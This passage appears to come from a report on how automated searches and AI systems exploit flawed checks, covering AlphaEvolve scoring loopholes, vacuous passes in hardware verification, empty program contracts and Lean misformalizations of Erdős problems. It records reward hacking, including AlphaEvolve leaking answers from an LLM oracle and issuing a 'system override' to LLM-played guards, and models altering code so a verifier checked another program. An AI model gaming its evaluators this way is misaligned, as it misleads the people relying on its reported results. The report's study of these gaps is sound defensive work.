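Georgiev and colleagues changed the score so that crowding no longer helped. They scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1. For each vertex, their code sorted the distances to the other vertices, picked the four consecutive distances closest in value, and measured how far these departed from their average, as a ratio. It then divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

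In the octagon, the error at the end points of each group is about 2.75h², where h is the length of the shortest side. (The paper's formula gives an error of 1 for a perfect match, so this calculation subtracts 1.) The repaired score divides the error by h², so it stays at about 2.75 however small h becomes. Dividing by h would have left 2.75h, which the search could still reduce by crowding the points. With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has at least three others at the same distance from it, but none with four. Mathematicians already knew that polygons with three existed.

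### Functions that misbehave between the samples

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried went wrong because of numerical integration. The problem concerns how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. The task is to maximize the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the function's integral. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 had to be a mistake.

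The code let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the system eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score. Numerical integration evaluates a function at selected points and estimates its values in between. The function 1 + cos(200πx), for instance, equals 2 at each of the 101 points in the earlier example, so an estimate from those points would put its integral at 2, when the true value is 1.

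In hindsight, Georgiev and colleagues would have allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of equal intervals. The overlap of two such functions changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of intervals, so its highest and lowest values occur at those shifts, and code that tests only those shifts finds both. On a related problem with step functions, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper limit on a constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

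The paper also mentions that the system exploited code that checked conditions such as positivity only at separate points, as in the cosine example. A finer grid makes this harder, but a function that oscillates faster can still pass. Limiting the function's slope makes it possible to rule this out. If the slope stays between −L and L and the samples are h apart, every point is within h/2 of a sample, so the function cannot fall more than Lh/2 below the nearest sampled value. Code that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every sample guarantees that the function is never negative. The slope of cos(200πx) reaches 200π, so the function would need a value of at least π at every sample, but it never exceeds 1.

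### Scores that depended on another language model

In two experiments, the scoring code relied on language models. In the first, a guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified hidden mathematical functions. Each correct guess earned 1,000 units. The program could spend 1 unit to evaluate the function at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it.

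Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so Georgiev and colleagues used a very cheap model. Early programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wordings that led the oracle to reveal the function, for instance by replying that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. The best programs got the oracle to do this as quickly as possible. The oracle had been instructed not to reveal the function, but nothing in the score enforced this.

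The researchers then made the code accept only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treat any other reply as "yes", so a program could get only one of two answers however it worded its question. This stopped the leak, but the oracle still often made mistakes on complicated functions. The resulting programs beat those that could not consult a language model, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

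The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. The doors hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind door A. The player could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards in all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time. It averaged $83 because the guards could not reliably answer questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried to manipulate the guards, proposing in one comment to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". It earned $110 in every arrangement by using its question to announce a system override and order the guard to answer truthfully whatever its role.

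The final strategy was an exploit, since it won by making the guards abandon the rules of the puzzle. But the earlier strategy, which solved the puzzle as intended, had scored $27 less because of faults in the simulation. The comment in the code distinguished attacking the simulation from playing by the rules.

### A tiling program scored on perfect squares

The scoring code for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad checked each case properly, but there was a gap in the cases it tested. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For an n × n grid, a simple construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 2,025, that is 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048.

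Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to write a tiling program that worked for every size n, but scored the programs only on perfect squares such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. When the researchers ran one of them on other sizes, it used the fewest possible tiles for some and too many for others. Only 45 of the first 2,025 whole numbers are perfect squares, so the scoring left out almost 98 percent of the sizes in that range.

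Whether this was an exploit depends on which problem the researchers wanted solved. The olympiad problem covers only 2,025, which is 45², and the program gives the best tiling for that grid. It does not prove that no better tiling exists, which is the harder part of the question. In the prompt, the researchers requested a method that works on every grid, which the program does not provide. The best construction for perfect squares differs somewhat from the best general construction, so the score did not lead the search towards the general one.

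### Scoring only what the code can guarantee

In his post, Tao says that writing scoring code that a search cannot exploit takes considerable human effort. He recommends using exact or interval arithmetic and assuming the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as whole numbers or fractions. In a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker that rounded with a slower one that used fractions, and described the fast one as leaky. When they searched for arrangements of points and lines with many crossings at the points, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts, so that the code could check exactly whether a line passed through a point. This excluded legitimate answers, because some arrangements cannot meet these restrictions.

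Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. If the whole range is above zero, the number is positive. The method is less useful for proving that two numbers are equal, because a range for their difference that contains zero also contains numbers very close to zero. In the polygon problem, it could detect distances that were clearly different but could not by itself confirm that four of them were the same.

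A mathematical argument can sometimes prove that an exact solution exists near an approximate one. One of the problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its score measured how much the spheres overlapped, and rounding often kept this from reaching zero. But simple mathematical results guaranteed that an exact arrangement existed nearby once the overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, so it was safe to accept overlaps that small. In another problem, about sets of unusually small size, the researchers obtained a machine-checked proof of one of AlphaEvolve's constructions.

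When no such theorem is available, the scoring code can exclude cases it measures inaccurately. Two infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 touch when their central lines are exactly 2 apart. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a quantity that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. Georgiev and colleagues therefore required the cylinders to meet within a cube 100 units wide, which ruled out nearly parallel pairs that met far away. AlphaEvolve then found seven cylinders that all touched one another with a total error of about 10⁻²³. For eight cylinders, it could not get the error below 0.003.

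They scored the moving sofa problem even more conservatively. The problem is to find the largest shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of positions, and the code removed every part of the shape that left the corridor. If the code checked only those positions, part of the sofa could pass through the corner of the wall while moving from one position to the next, much as Cheney's soft robots sank into the ground between time steps.

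The repaired code counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. One way to prove this is to limit how far any point can travel in a step and keep every point at least that far from the walls. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, Georgiev and colleagues made each step very small and counted only the small cells of the sofa that stayed inside throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2 percent below their estimate of 1.84 for the same sofa. Even the guaranteed volume exceeded their estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

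## Rules satisfied because their condition never arises

Georgiev and colleagues made their sofa score reliable by covering the whole movement instead of a sample of positions. Formal verification provides the same coverage for rules in general by proving that a rule holds in every case a design can meet. But a rule of the form "if A then B" also holds in every case if A never happens. For example, a shop that never opens satisfies the rule that every customer must be served within five minutes. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*.

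### Requests that nobody can make

Suppose an engineer designs an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection. One rule is that every request is eventually granted. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the rule is

G(request → F grant)

where G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if … then". A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a design, can decide whether the rule holds. If a wiring mistake keeps the request line at zero, the part in brackets is true at every moment. The design passes, even if it is incapable of granting anything.

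Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh of IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of rules passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, before engineers had corrected anything. The figure is a rough estimate based on the team's experience at one company rather than a controlled count. They also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the environment, meaning the model of whatever surrounds the design. For the arbiter, the problem could be the stuck request line, a rule that refers to the wrong signal, or a simulated device that never sends a request.

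The team automated the search for vacuous passes and published a fuller account in 2001. Their method replaces one chosen part of a rule and checks the rule again. Kupferman and Vardi (2003) extended the method to every part of a rule and to a wider class of rules. They define a design as satisfying a rule vacuously if the rule holds and would still hold no matter what replaced some part of it.

Nobody can try every replacement, but if the part occurs only once in the rule, it is enough to try the one that makes the rule hardest to satisfy. For "grant", that replacement is a statement that is always false.

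1. Check the original rule, G(request → F grant). Suppose it passes.
2. Replace "grant" with "false". Something false never becomes true later, so the rule now requires that no request ever occurs.
3. Check the new rule. If it passes, no request can occur, and the original pass was vacuous.
4. If it fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a run with a request in it. The original rule holds in every run, so this run must also contain the grant.

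The run from the last step is called an *interesting witness*. It gives the engineer an example of the rule at work, which a report of success alone does not.

Kupferman and Vardi's version also tests "request". Because "request" is the rule's "if" condition, replacing it with "true" makes the rule hardest to satisfy. The rule becomes G F grant, which means that grants never stop coming. An arbiter that issues a grant every fourth cycle passes this check whether or not anyone requests one. That may be a good design, so a vacuous pass in this wider sense warrants a closer look but does not prove that anything is wrong.

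| Design | Original rule | "Grant" replaced with "false" | "Request" replaced with "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests can occur, and no grants do | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Requests occur, and a grant comes every fourth cycle regardless | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Grants come only after requests, which may stop | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The same, but each grant comes a million cycles late | Holds | Fails | Fails |

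A part of a rule that appears twice is harder to test. For example, a rule might require that a request, once made, stay active until it is granted. Replacing "request" with "true" in the first half makes the rule harder to satisfy, but doing so in the second half makes it easier. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Gurfinkel and Chechik with extending the definition to such cases in 2004.

Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops*, but there is no equivalent for the commands and test suites used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. A vacuity check would have helped with the libtiff tests that were based only on GenProg's exit code.

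Tools for checking financial programs on blockchains use a simple variant. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes adding the assertion "false" to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input ever reaches the end. In its example, a rule begins by looking up the balance of an account for which the program always rejects the lookup, so every run aborts before reaching the property the rule is supposed to test.

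### Controllers that block their surroundings

In model checking, an engineer supplies the design, and a vacuous pass is usually an accident. In *reactive synthesis*, software builds the design from the rules, so its search can arrive at a vacuous solution. The controller must meet certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. But a controller can often influence its environment, and if it prevents the environment from satisfying an assumption, it no longer has to meet the guarantees.

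*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The software controls the first robot, which starts at the lower right and must keep returning to the lower right and upper left corners. The second starts at the lower left, and the software may assume that it keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners. The robots take turns to move, at most one cell at a time, and cannot share a cell.

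The assumption is there to rule out the second robot parking in the middle column forever, so the first robot can wait for it to pass. But slugs, a standard synthesis tool, produced a different strategy. If the second robot goes to the upper row, the first moves into the lower left corner and stays there. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the middle column and traps it. Either way, the second robot can no longer keep visiting both of its corners, which makes the assumption false. The rule therefore holds even though the first robot never visits the upper left corner.

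Replacing the first robot's guarantees with "false" would expose this strategy, because the rule would still hold. A strategy that blocked the second robot in only some runs could pass that check, since another run would be an interesting witness. Majumdar and colleagues therefore impose the stronger requirement that every point in every run has some continuation in which the environment meets its recurring goals. They call a controller that satisfies this requirement *non-conflicting*.

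They could not express this as another rule about individual runs. A run in which the second robot stands still forever might come from a robot that was trapped or from one that never tried to move. The two cases differ only in which other moves were open to the robot.

Instead, they changed the algorithm. The standard method finds the positions from which the controller can win, but it does not distinguish between positions where the first robot can reach its own goal and positions where it can keep the other robot from reaching one. The new method builds the winning set outward from the first robot's goals. It adds a position only if some path leads from there to those goals and the first robot can keep the play within suitable positions along the way. A position in which both robots are permanently stuck has no such path, so it never enters the set.

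A robot might still reach all its own goals while preventing the other from reaching one of its goals. The software checks whether this is possible and, if so, adds that goal to the first robot's list of guarantees. This doesn't make the original task harder, because the first robot only had to meet its guarantees in runs where the second met its goals.

In the original maze, the standard method returned a blocking strategy with 10 internal states, while the new method's strategy had 46. In a maze with 20 rows, the strategies had 64 and 5,799 states, and the new method took 201 seconds, compared with 21 for the standard method. The standard method returned blocking strategies for every maze size tested. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the second robot jump over the first, the strategies for the original maze had 35 and 50 states, so the blocking strategies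 had been smaller mostly because they didn't do the task.

The new requirement also has a gap, because it assumes that the environment can take any route the rules allow. Suppose the second robot has to recharge at the lower left before it can go to the upper right, but the model omits its battery. The first robot's strategy may leave open only the direct route. The requirement is then met in the model, even though the second robot cannot use that route.

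### Program contracts that require nothing

Verified programming has the same if-then structure. A *contract* on a piece of code requires the output to meet a postcondition whenever the input meets a precondition. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, proves that code meets its contract for all inputs. Verus does the same for Rust, and the proof checker Lean can also do it. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input meets it and any code passes, just as a theorem with contradictory assumptions is true whatever its conclusion. If the postcondition is missing or always true, inputs can still meet the precondition, but any output is accepted.

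In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written Dafny programs lack a postcondition. Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, made ten attempts at each of 164 standard exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the attempts, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they finish and that their operations are well defined. Most of the code was probably right, since about 93 percent of the attempts passed the exercises' basic tests, but the proofs added little evidence of that.

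Much of this is due to the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from an earlier system and whose worked example also had no postcondition. The result therefore shows that an acceptance rate can mean little, but it doesn't measure how well the model writes contracts when asked.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found in *Spec-Harness* that the prompt matters a great deal for Java contracts too. With two sets of prompts from earlier research, about a third of the contracts that the verifier accepted had no postcondition. With another set, the share was 2.6 percent. The share across all 14,936 accepted contracts was 22.7 percent, though about 5 percent of these contracts came from older tools without language models. In 1,888 cases the output was the original code with no contract. In 5.6 percent of cases a model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program.

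Software can find many empty contracts automatically. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* presents a check for Dafny that identifies which facts each proof used. If a proof did not use the property it was supposed to establish, the assumptions contradict one another. If it did not use some line of code, the contract does not constrain what that line does.

### Rules that apply but are wrong

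A vacuity check tests whether the parts of a rule make a difference, but not whether the rule specifies the right behavior. The arbiter that responds a million cycles late passes all the checks in the table, because "eventually" sets no deadline. An engineer who looked at the interesting witness might notice the delay, but only if they knew that it mattered.

In a programming example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a condition named MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result is not negative. Code that always returns 0 therefore passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The contract is not vacuous, since it applies to every list and a result of −1 would break it.

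To see how common such contracts are, they used their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to a separately written specification. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) on another. Faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests, could account for some of these failures. The other 1,316 verified programs in the second set passed the tests, but only 535 of them had contracts that passed further checks, so correct code often came with a contract that did not properly describe the task.

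Misu and colleagues describe a Java contract whose postcondition is too weak and whose precondition is too strict. The function swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The AI-written postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so code that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. Only 35.6 percent of the accepted contracts both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

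Testing a contract on wrong outputs can reveal what it fails to forbid. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with contracts for Verus. After experts had reviewed the contracts, the researchers turned 85 percent of the postconditions into runnable tests and ran them on deliberately wrong answers, which exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The draft contract accepted −9 and −8 because it did not require each position to be either −1 or at least zero. The rules for −1 did not apply to −9, so the wrong answer satisfied them vacuously. A vacuity check on the correct program would have missed this, since that program does return −1 for some lists.

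Dafny can expose a weak postcondition without running the program. When code calls a function, the verifier uses only the function's contract, not its body. If a test calls the faulty maximum function on 5, 3, 7 and asserts that the result is 7, the verifier cannot prove the assertion, because the contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such assertions consistently caught weak postconditions in a set of 110 Dafny programs, including cases where the function's own proof had succeeded. With these tests and repeated attempts, two language models together solved 98.2 percent of the set.

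Writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle on problems of this size. The best model that Xie and colleagues tested wrote acceptable code for 97.5 percent of the problems and acceptable contracts for 57.2 percent, but proofs for only 13.8 percent. By October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,007 problems in their copy of the benchmark, at a median of 3.4 minutes per proof (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).

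They first had to restate every contract for their own tool, and accidentally weakening a contract would have made its proof easier. They ran 658 of the restated contracts against the benchmark's right and wrong answers. An AI agent compared another 169, whose tests could not finish, with the originals. They checked two more by examining every answer the contracts accepted, and reviewed a sample of 40 from the remaining 178. They found no weakened contracts, but 138 contracts were not checked individually.

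## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

Serbanuta and colleagues could test many of their restated contracts on answers that the benchmark had already marked right or wrong. Mathematicians who restate an unsolved conjecture for a proof checker have no such answers, so they must rely largely on reading to judge whether the restatement means the same as the original. If it does not, a prover can settle the restatement without settling the conjecture.

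A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes a *formal statement*, a mathematical claim written in a language the checker can process. In Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that acceptance shows the statement follows from the declared axioms, given the definitions and libraries it relies on. Acceptance does not show that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. A formal statement with a different meaning is a *misformalization*.

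Much of the difficulty lies in the definitions. Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Subtracting them never gives less than 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing them rounds down, so 1 / 2 equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of research problems in Lean, gives the example of asking what 1 / 2 × 2 equals. If the question does not specify the type of number, a solver can answer 1, using fractions, or 0, using natural numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of either.

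### Problems answered as written

The best figures on how often a correct proof misses the intended problem come from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study that used no proof checker. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, on the 700 that the site still listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its built-in verifier checked them in ordinary language too. The verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and human mathematicians then graded them.

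Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50, or 79 percent of the correct answers, were valid proofs about a different problem, so a flawless checker would have passed them.

Most of the 50 relied on an unintended meaning of a term. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the researchers had not given them to Aletheia, so it often used a meaning that was legitimate elsewhere in mathematics. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to more than one way of combining two functions. In other cases, the problem on the website had a copying error or a missing condition, or Erdős's own statement had a similar mistake. The unintended version was often, but not always, trivial.

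The graders spent the most time on the last step, checking whether each correct answer addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature. This step substantially reduced the number of answers considered meaningful. Of the 13 that remained, five appeared to be new and eight matched published solutions.

The 79 percent is not an error rate for machine-checked proofs. Someone who writes a problem in Lean has to choose one meaning of "convolution", and others can see that choice and object to it. A careful translator who followed Bloom's conventions would have avoided many of the 50. But if Erdős's own text omitted a condition, the Lean version probably would have omitted it too.

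Erdős 75 had a flaw of that kind. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's *chromatic number* is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. An *independent set* is a set of points with no lines between them. The problem on the website asked whether some graph has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though its finite parts are easy to colour. The exact condition was that, for every ε > 0, every part with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

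Aletheia answered yes, in three steps.

1. A theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 supplies a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite part that needs k colours, for k of 3 or more, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points.
2. A part with n points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours.
3. The points of the commonest colour form an independent set, and there are at least n ÷ (log₂ log₂ n + 3) of them. For large n, this is more than n^(1−ε).

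The proof is correct, and the problem it solves is not trivial. A second model at Google DeepMind proved a stronger version, in which every finite part with n points has an independent set of at least n/4 points. The researchers repaired one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra axiom about infinite sets. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that the problem on the website was not the one Erdős had intended.

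The statement was missing a condition on the size of the graph. Feng and colleagues' corrected wording of the stronger version requires a graph with ℵ₁ points as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. The second model's graph has 2^ℵ₁ points, a larger infinity. Keeping only ℵ₁ of those points would not meet the corrected requirement, because the colouring argument in the model's proof shows that any ℵ₁ of them need only countably many colours.

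Erdős left out the condition in a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site copied the problem accurately from there, so comparing the site with its source would not have revealed the mistake. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with two colleagues and in another 1995 paper.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to produce a machine-checked proof of Erdős 124, a problem about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. The Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the proof also worked without it.

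The larger doubt was about which problem Erdős had meant. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), an online discussion that Anh Nguyễn started, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two obscure problem collections in 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier version, with a proof short enough for a mathematics competition. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and misstated it. But he noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996 and cannot settle the question, but the kernel correctly accepted the proof in either case.

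### How a translation changes the question

*Formal Conjectures* records such errors more systematically. The collection holds 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems, 2,923 solved ones and many simpler supporting facts. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution, but the project has still had to repair 291 misformalizations. It sorts them into three levels by where the fault lies. At the *translation* level, the original problem is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version misstates it. At the *underspecified* level, the original is accurate but leaves details for the reader to fill in. At the *source* level, the original does not say what its author intended.

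| Level | Type of error | What goes wrong | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the text differently from how the writer expected | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | Lean's numbers, operations or definitions behave unexpectedly | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer drops a condition or uses the wrong logical structure | 140 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The original relies on something experts take for granted | 23 |
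| Source | Reporting | The problem changes as people repeat it | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The original contains a genuine mistake | 1 |

A misplaced bracket caused one of the syntactic errors. Erdős 1054 is the question of whether a certain ratio f(n)/n reaches arbitrarily high values as n grows, which mathematicians write as "its upper limit is infinity". The bracket put "is infinity" inside the limit, which changed the question in the Lean version to whether f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n. This is impossible because f(n) and n are both finite.

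One semantic error caused vacuous satisfaction, which hardware engineers also look for. A contributor defined polynomials with only odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives each polynomial a coefficient for every power of x and sets those above the highest power to zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and every theorem about such polynomials was vacuously true. The corrected definition checks coefficients only up to the highest power.

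Misrepresentation was the most common type. Erdős problem 944 is whether, for certain numbers k and r, some graph has a particular property. The first Lean version was about whether such a graph exists on a set of points fixed in advance. If that set is a single point, for example, there is almost no choice of graph. The repaired version lets the solver choose the points as well as the lines.

Problem 58 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether adding a member of one to a member of the other must sometimes give a composite number. Green meant this for large N, an implicit convention that any specialist would assume, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1, both sets can only be {1}. Their only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer to the Lean version was no.

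The only mathematical error at the source was in Erdős 728. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks for examples in which a and b are each larger than εn and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n, for given positive numbers ε and C. If ε is less than 1, a = b = n is a solution for any large enough n. Both products are then n! × n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is eventually larger than C log n. Erdős wanted an excess of roughly log n and no more, so the corrected version adds an upper limit on the excess.

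Trying to write a problem in Lean can also improve the original. Erdős 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients that cannot be factored. The original question was whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is *(k − 2)-power-free*, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it.

With k = 3, this asks for infinitely many values of f(n) that no prime divides. Such a value can only be 1 or −1, and a cubic takes each of those at most three times, so the answer is trivially no. Larger values of k have a less obvious problem. Consider

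f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8,

which has k = 5 and cannot be factored. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, so f(n) is always a multiple of 8, or 2³. It is therefore never 3-power-free. After several attempts at a Lean version, the revised problem requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. It also requires that, for every prime p, there is at least one n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n), which excludes this example.

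Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 repairs, or 87 percent, whereas the problems in the Aletheia study came from conventions and faulty sources. The two sets of figures are hard to compare. The repairs include only errors that somebody noticed, and the project considers translation errors the easiest for a Lean expert to fix, since fixing them requires no specialist knowledge of the problem. So source errors may be more common than the table suggests.

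### Proofs and disproofs that expose a bad statement

People find some of these errors by reading, but automated provers expose many others by solving the problem too easily. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly have AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations. If experts have failed for decades to settle a conjecture and a program disproves the Lean version in a few lines, the Lean version probably misstates the conjecture.

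AlphaProof helped to clarify Erdős 918 in this way. The problem asks for a very large graph in which every subgraph with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number ℵ₀, the infinity of the whole numbers. Erdős and András Hajnal had written "at most ℵ₀" in a 1968 paper, but Erdős left out "at most" in a paper the next year. Without those words, the answer is trivially no, because a subgraph can keep ℵ₁ of the points and drop all the lines, so that one colour is enough. Visitors to Bloom's site noticed this flaw. The 1968 paper also said that a subgraph must keep every line between its points, which blocks that argument, but AlphaProof found a trivial solution for this reading too. The maintainers then restored "at most".

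*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports similar results with a different system, a simple program that sends a language model back to revise its Lean proof until the proof passes an outside check or the money runs out. The program settled eight of the 236 targets it was given, all of which *Formal Conjectures* listed as open. It also exposed several misformalizations by finding short disproofs. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Moalla and colleagues rate these finds as highly as the new proofs, and the maintainers have since repaired most of the statements.

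A short disproof of a formal statement can mean that the conjecture itself is false, not that it was formalized incorrectly. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude Fable 5, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the counterexample as a single explicit map in three dimensions. The collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal disproof of that statement confirmed the result. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. According to Liu, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

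The method also misses errors that leave a problem about as hard as before. Erdős 124 looked suspicious because its solution was so easy, but Erdős 75 had no such warning sign. The maintainers therefore inspect the statement by hand whenever anyone claims to have settled an open problem. They also add small test lemmas to check that new definitions behave as expected.

An audit of 100 statements from an early release found that 14 did not match their sources. The audit combined manual checks, language models and repairs already made to the collection.

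| Effect of the error | Statements |
|---|---|
| Changed the meaning slightly, but left a valid problem at least as hard | 7 |
| Made the statement impossible to prove | 4 |
| Weakened the intended claim | 3 |

Only the three weakened statements could let a prover get credit for proving less than the intended result, and at most two of them had a trivial shortcut. A prover can use up its whole budget on the four impossible statements, and a correct proof of the intended theorem will not count.

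The maintainers regard 14 percent as a minimum. With a sample of only 100, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent. The sample contained no open problems, and half of it was simple supporting statements, such as test lemmas and textbook exercises. The rate for open conjectures could well be higher, because they tend to involve more complicated definitions and nobody has a proof to compare them with.

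### Matching a formal result to a famous problem

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs much faster than people could read the theorem statements. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that such code is an important signal, but that if an AI wrote it, readers need to run some tests first. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run these tests systematically. Experts did examine the theorem statements for the most famous problems.

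One of these was OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI submitted its material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, which published its progress in a series of statements. In the 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

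Douglas and colleagues reported the outcome on 25 November. They wrote that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

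Existence theorems are especially prone to this kind of gap. They state that at least one object has all the properties on a list, so each missing property admits more objects and makes the theorem easier to prove. OpenAI's list was too short to single out Yang–Mills theory, but the theory it constructed turned out to have the missing properties too. In this report's terms, the written problem was misposed, but the solution was not an exploit. The kernel would have accepted the original theorem whether or not the theory had those properties. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker cannot detect either.

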